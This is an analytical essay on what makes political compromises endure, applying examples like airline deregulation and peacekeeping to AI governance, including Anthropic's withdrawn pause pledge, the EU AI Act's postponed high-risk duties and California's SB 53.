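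Other research gives more weight to enforcement and the distribution of power. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) cites Page Fortna's finding that United Nations peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by about 50 per cent in the decade after the Cold War. Peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep, so selection is unlikely to explain this result. They resemble the outside checks that critics want for AI companies, since they can detect and deter violations. Caplan also cites evidence that promises to share power help settlements endure, and an earlier finding by Nilsson that deals signed by every rebel group don't necessarily last. The consequences for breaking an agreement may matter more than getting every party to sign it.

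### Why some reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had support from both parties and closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. Congress soon raised rates again and later created new tax breaks. The groups that wanted special treatment still existed, and so did the congressional committees that could give it.

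Airline deregulation lasted much better. A 1978 law phased out federal control of fares and routes, and the agency responsible for it closed at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, and new companies entered the market. Restoring the old system would have required creating a new agency and disrupting businesses that had spent heavily on adapting.

Patashnik argues that broad agreement on the day of the vote isn't enough for a reform to last, and that reforms survive when they break up the institutions behind the old policy and give people reasons to invest in the new one. This fits the model above, because investment makes the existing rule more valuable to those who have adapted to it, and abolishing an old agency makes the change harder to reverse. However, a handful of cases can't show how often this happens, and airlines differ from AI companies in many ways.

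Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, with its permanent regulator and licensing system, also fits the argument. California's SB 53 created much less institutional structure. If it had kept its annual audits, some firms would have made their living auditing AI models, and insurers and customers might have relied on the results. Those businesses would have had a reason to defend the law. They might also have lobbied for undemanding audits, so a rule can last because it has strong support and still do little to protect people.

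### Three AI compromises under pressure

| Compromise | Were critics engaged? | Who could overturn it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Outside evaluators advised the company | Anthropic | Dropped |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, 2024 | Rights groups took part in the debate over the law | EU institutions | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Safety groups sponsored and helped negotiate it | California's legislature, Congress or the courts | In force, despite efforts to override state laws |

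#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safety measures as its models became more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, had advised on the policy, but neither it nor any other outsider could enforce the pledge.

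On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that omitted the pledge. It attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also said it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on risks, but this had not happened.

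Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. The ropes worked because he couldn't undo them, but Anthropic could undo its pledge whenever it chose. In the model's terms, p was 1, and little except the damage to its reputation discouraged it from doing so.

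Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, since a pause by one developer may only hand its lead to another. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a pledge to stop is useful only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. It could have made its original pledge conditional on what other companies did, as the Stop the AI Race marchers later proposed, though critics would have had less reason to welcome it.

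Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. That reaction could hurt other companies too, because critics who have seen one pledge dropped may give less in return for the next.

The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and lists four further versions by 8 July. The company publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, so critics can see every change but have no power to stop one.

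Anthropic lost some goodwill by dropping the pledge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the company faced mounting criticism from an AI safety community it had once counted as its closest ally. The loss was evidently bearable, since investors still bought Anthropic's shares when they went on sale that November. The shares then rose on the news that the company was delaying its next model.

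The delay came nine months after Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, so a company can act cautiously without being committed to doing so. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic is trustworthy, but a six-week delay that investors take well doesn't show what the company would do if stopping threatened its survival. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but this leaves the company to judge when that condition has been met.

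#### The European Union's high-risk duties

A law is much harder to withdraw than a company's pledge, but legislators can still postpone it. The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and the courts. Rights groups campaigned and gave evidence throughout the negotiations, and the Act that took effect in August 2024 was a compromise among EU institutions, governments, companies and campaigners. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later.

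In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply properly because the technical standards explaining how were late. More than a hundred civil society groups and unions opposed the package as a rollback of digital rights.

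The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the first duties would have begun. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The late standards explain part of the delay, since a company that has no settled method of testing for bias may test badly. But European leaders had also become more worried about falling behind the United States and China since they agreed the Act, which improved companies' chances of winning relief. This corresponds to the increase in p in the model. Engagement during the Act's drafting gave rights groups no veto over later amendments, and the institutions that had made the compromise were free to change it.

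The delay mainly affected critics concerned about discrimination and other harms to people's rights. One defence of the code of practice's weaker treatment of discrimination was that these high-risk rules would deal with it, but they now start later. If the new dates hold, most of the compromise's substance will survive, but the rules won't have protected people rejected by an unfair hiring system before December 2027.

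#### SB 53 and the efforts to override it

California's SB 53 was a compromise among companies, safety groups and state politicians, but they could not bind Congress, which can preempt state laws. A company that made a concession in Sacramento can therefore try to reverse it in Washington.

Such efforts began before SB 53 passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, after state attorneys general and governors from both parties objected, along with children's safety groups. Many of these objectors had little interest in catastrophic risk but wanted to keep their own states' laws. This broad group of voters and officeholders did more to protect state AI laws than any understanding between safety groups and AI companies could have.

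In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect as planned on 1 January 2026. It remains in force because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any similar bill that would override it.

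Engagement may have helped SB 53 slightly, since Anthropic took part in the compromise and later argued in Washington in defence of state laws. But its leaked draft bill shows how far it could compromise on that defence. The odds that such compromises last will change again when Democrats take over Congress in January, even if the companies and critics don't change what they have agreed.

A federal law that required testing and let the government block releases could protect people better than SB 53, a state law that mostly requires companies to follow their own plans. Critics who oppose any replacement for SB 53 might therefore end up protecting the weaker law.

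### When acceptance is enough

Engagement does the most to make a compromise last when everyone who could reopen it takes part in negotiating it and nobody is far from satisfied. In the model, a group at 60 needs only 7 more points to leave the compromise alone, and a better-informed clause or a fairer process might add them. Finland's nuclear waste repository was close to this case, because the municipality and the industry could each block a deal and had to find one that both preferred to a fight.

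Workers' influence over new technology in Scandinavia in the 1970s is a similar case. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, write that resistance to change was lower because workers had a say in how employers introduced automation, and they also mention the strong unions and worker protections of the time. The workers could have resisted effectively and had laws to fall back on, so it is hard to tell how much the participation itself contributed. A sceptic could cite the reduced resistance as evidence for S4, unless the workers got better technology in return.

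Law and enforcement matter more when one party can walk away alone, as Anthropic did. A contract, a licence condition or a statute with penalties changes the fact that p is 1, which goodwill built up in meetings does not. Critics can therefore rely more on the attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's restructuring than on a voluntary policy, provided the officials are willing to enforce them. Shifts in power matter most when the body that can overturn a compromise never took part in it, or when its membership changes. Critics then need allies in the next legislature more than they need a better relationship with the companies.

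Making a compromise last is worthwhile only if the compromise is good enough. Suppose a weak AI law would remove 10 units of risk a year for ten years, or 100 in total. Without it, an accident might lead after two years to a stricter law that would remove 30 units a year, or 240 over the remaining eight. The weak law is the worse choice if the stricter one would otherwise have more than about a 42 per cent chance of passing. Accepting the weak law looks better if it would make the stricter one more likely by revealing problems that officials could not otherwise see.

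New York's governor used California's SB 53 to argue against a stronger bill, which shows that a weak compromise can block a better one even where it has no legal force. Federal preemption would legally prevent states from passing stronger laws. Critics can guard against this by insisting on a minimum standard that states are free to exceed. A fixed review date would give critics another chance to strengthen the law, but it would also give companies a chance to weaken it.
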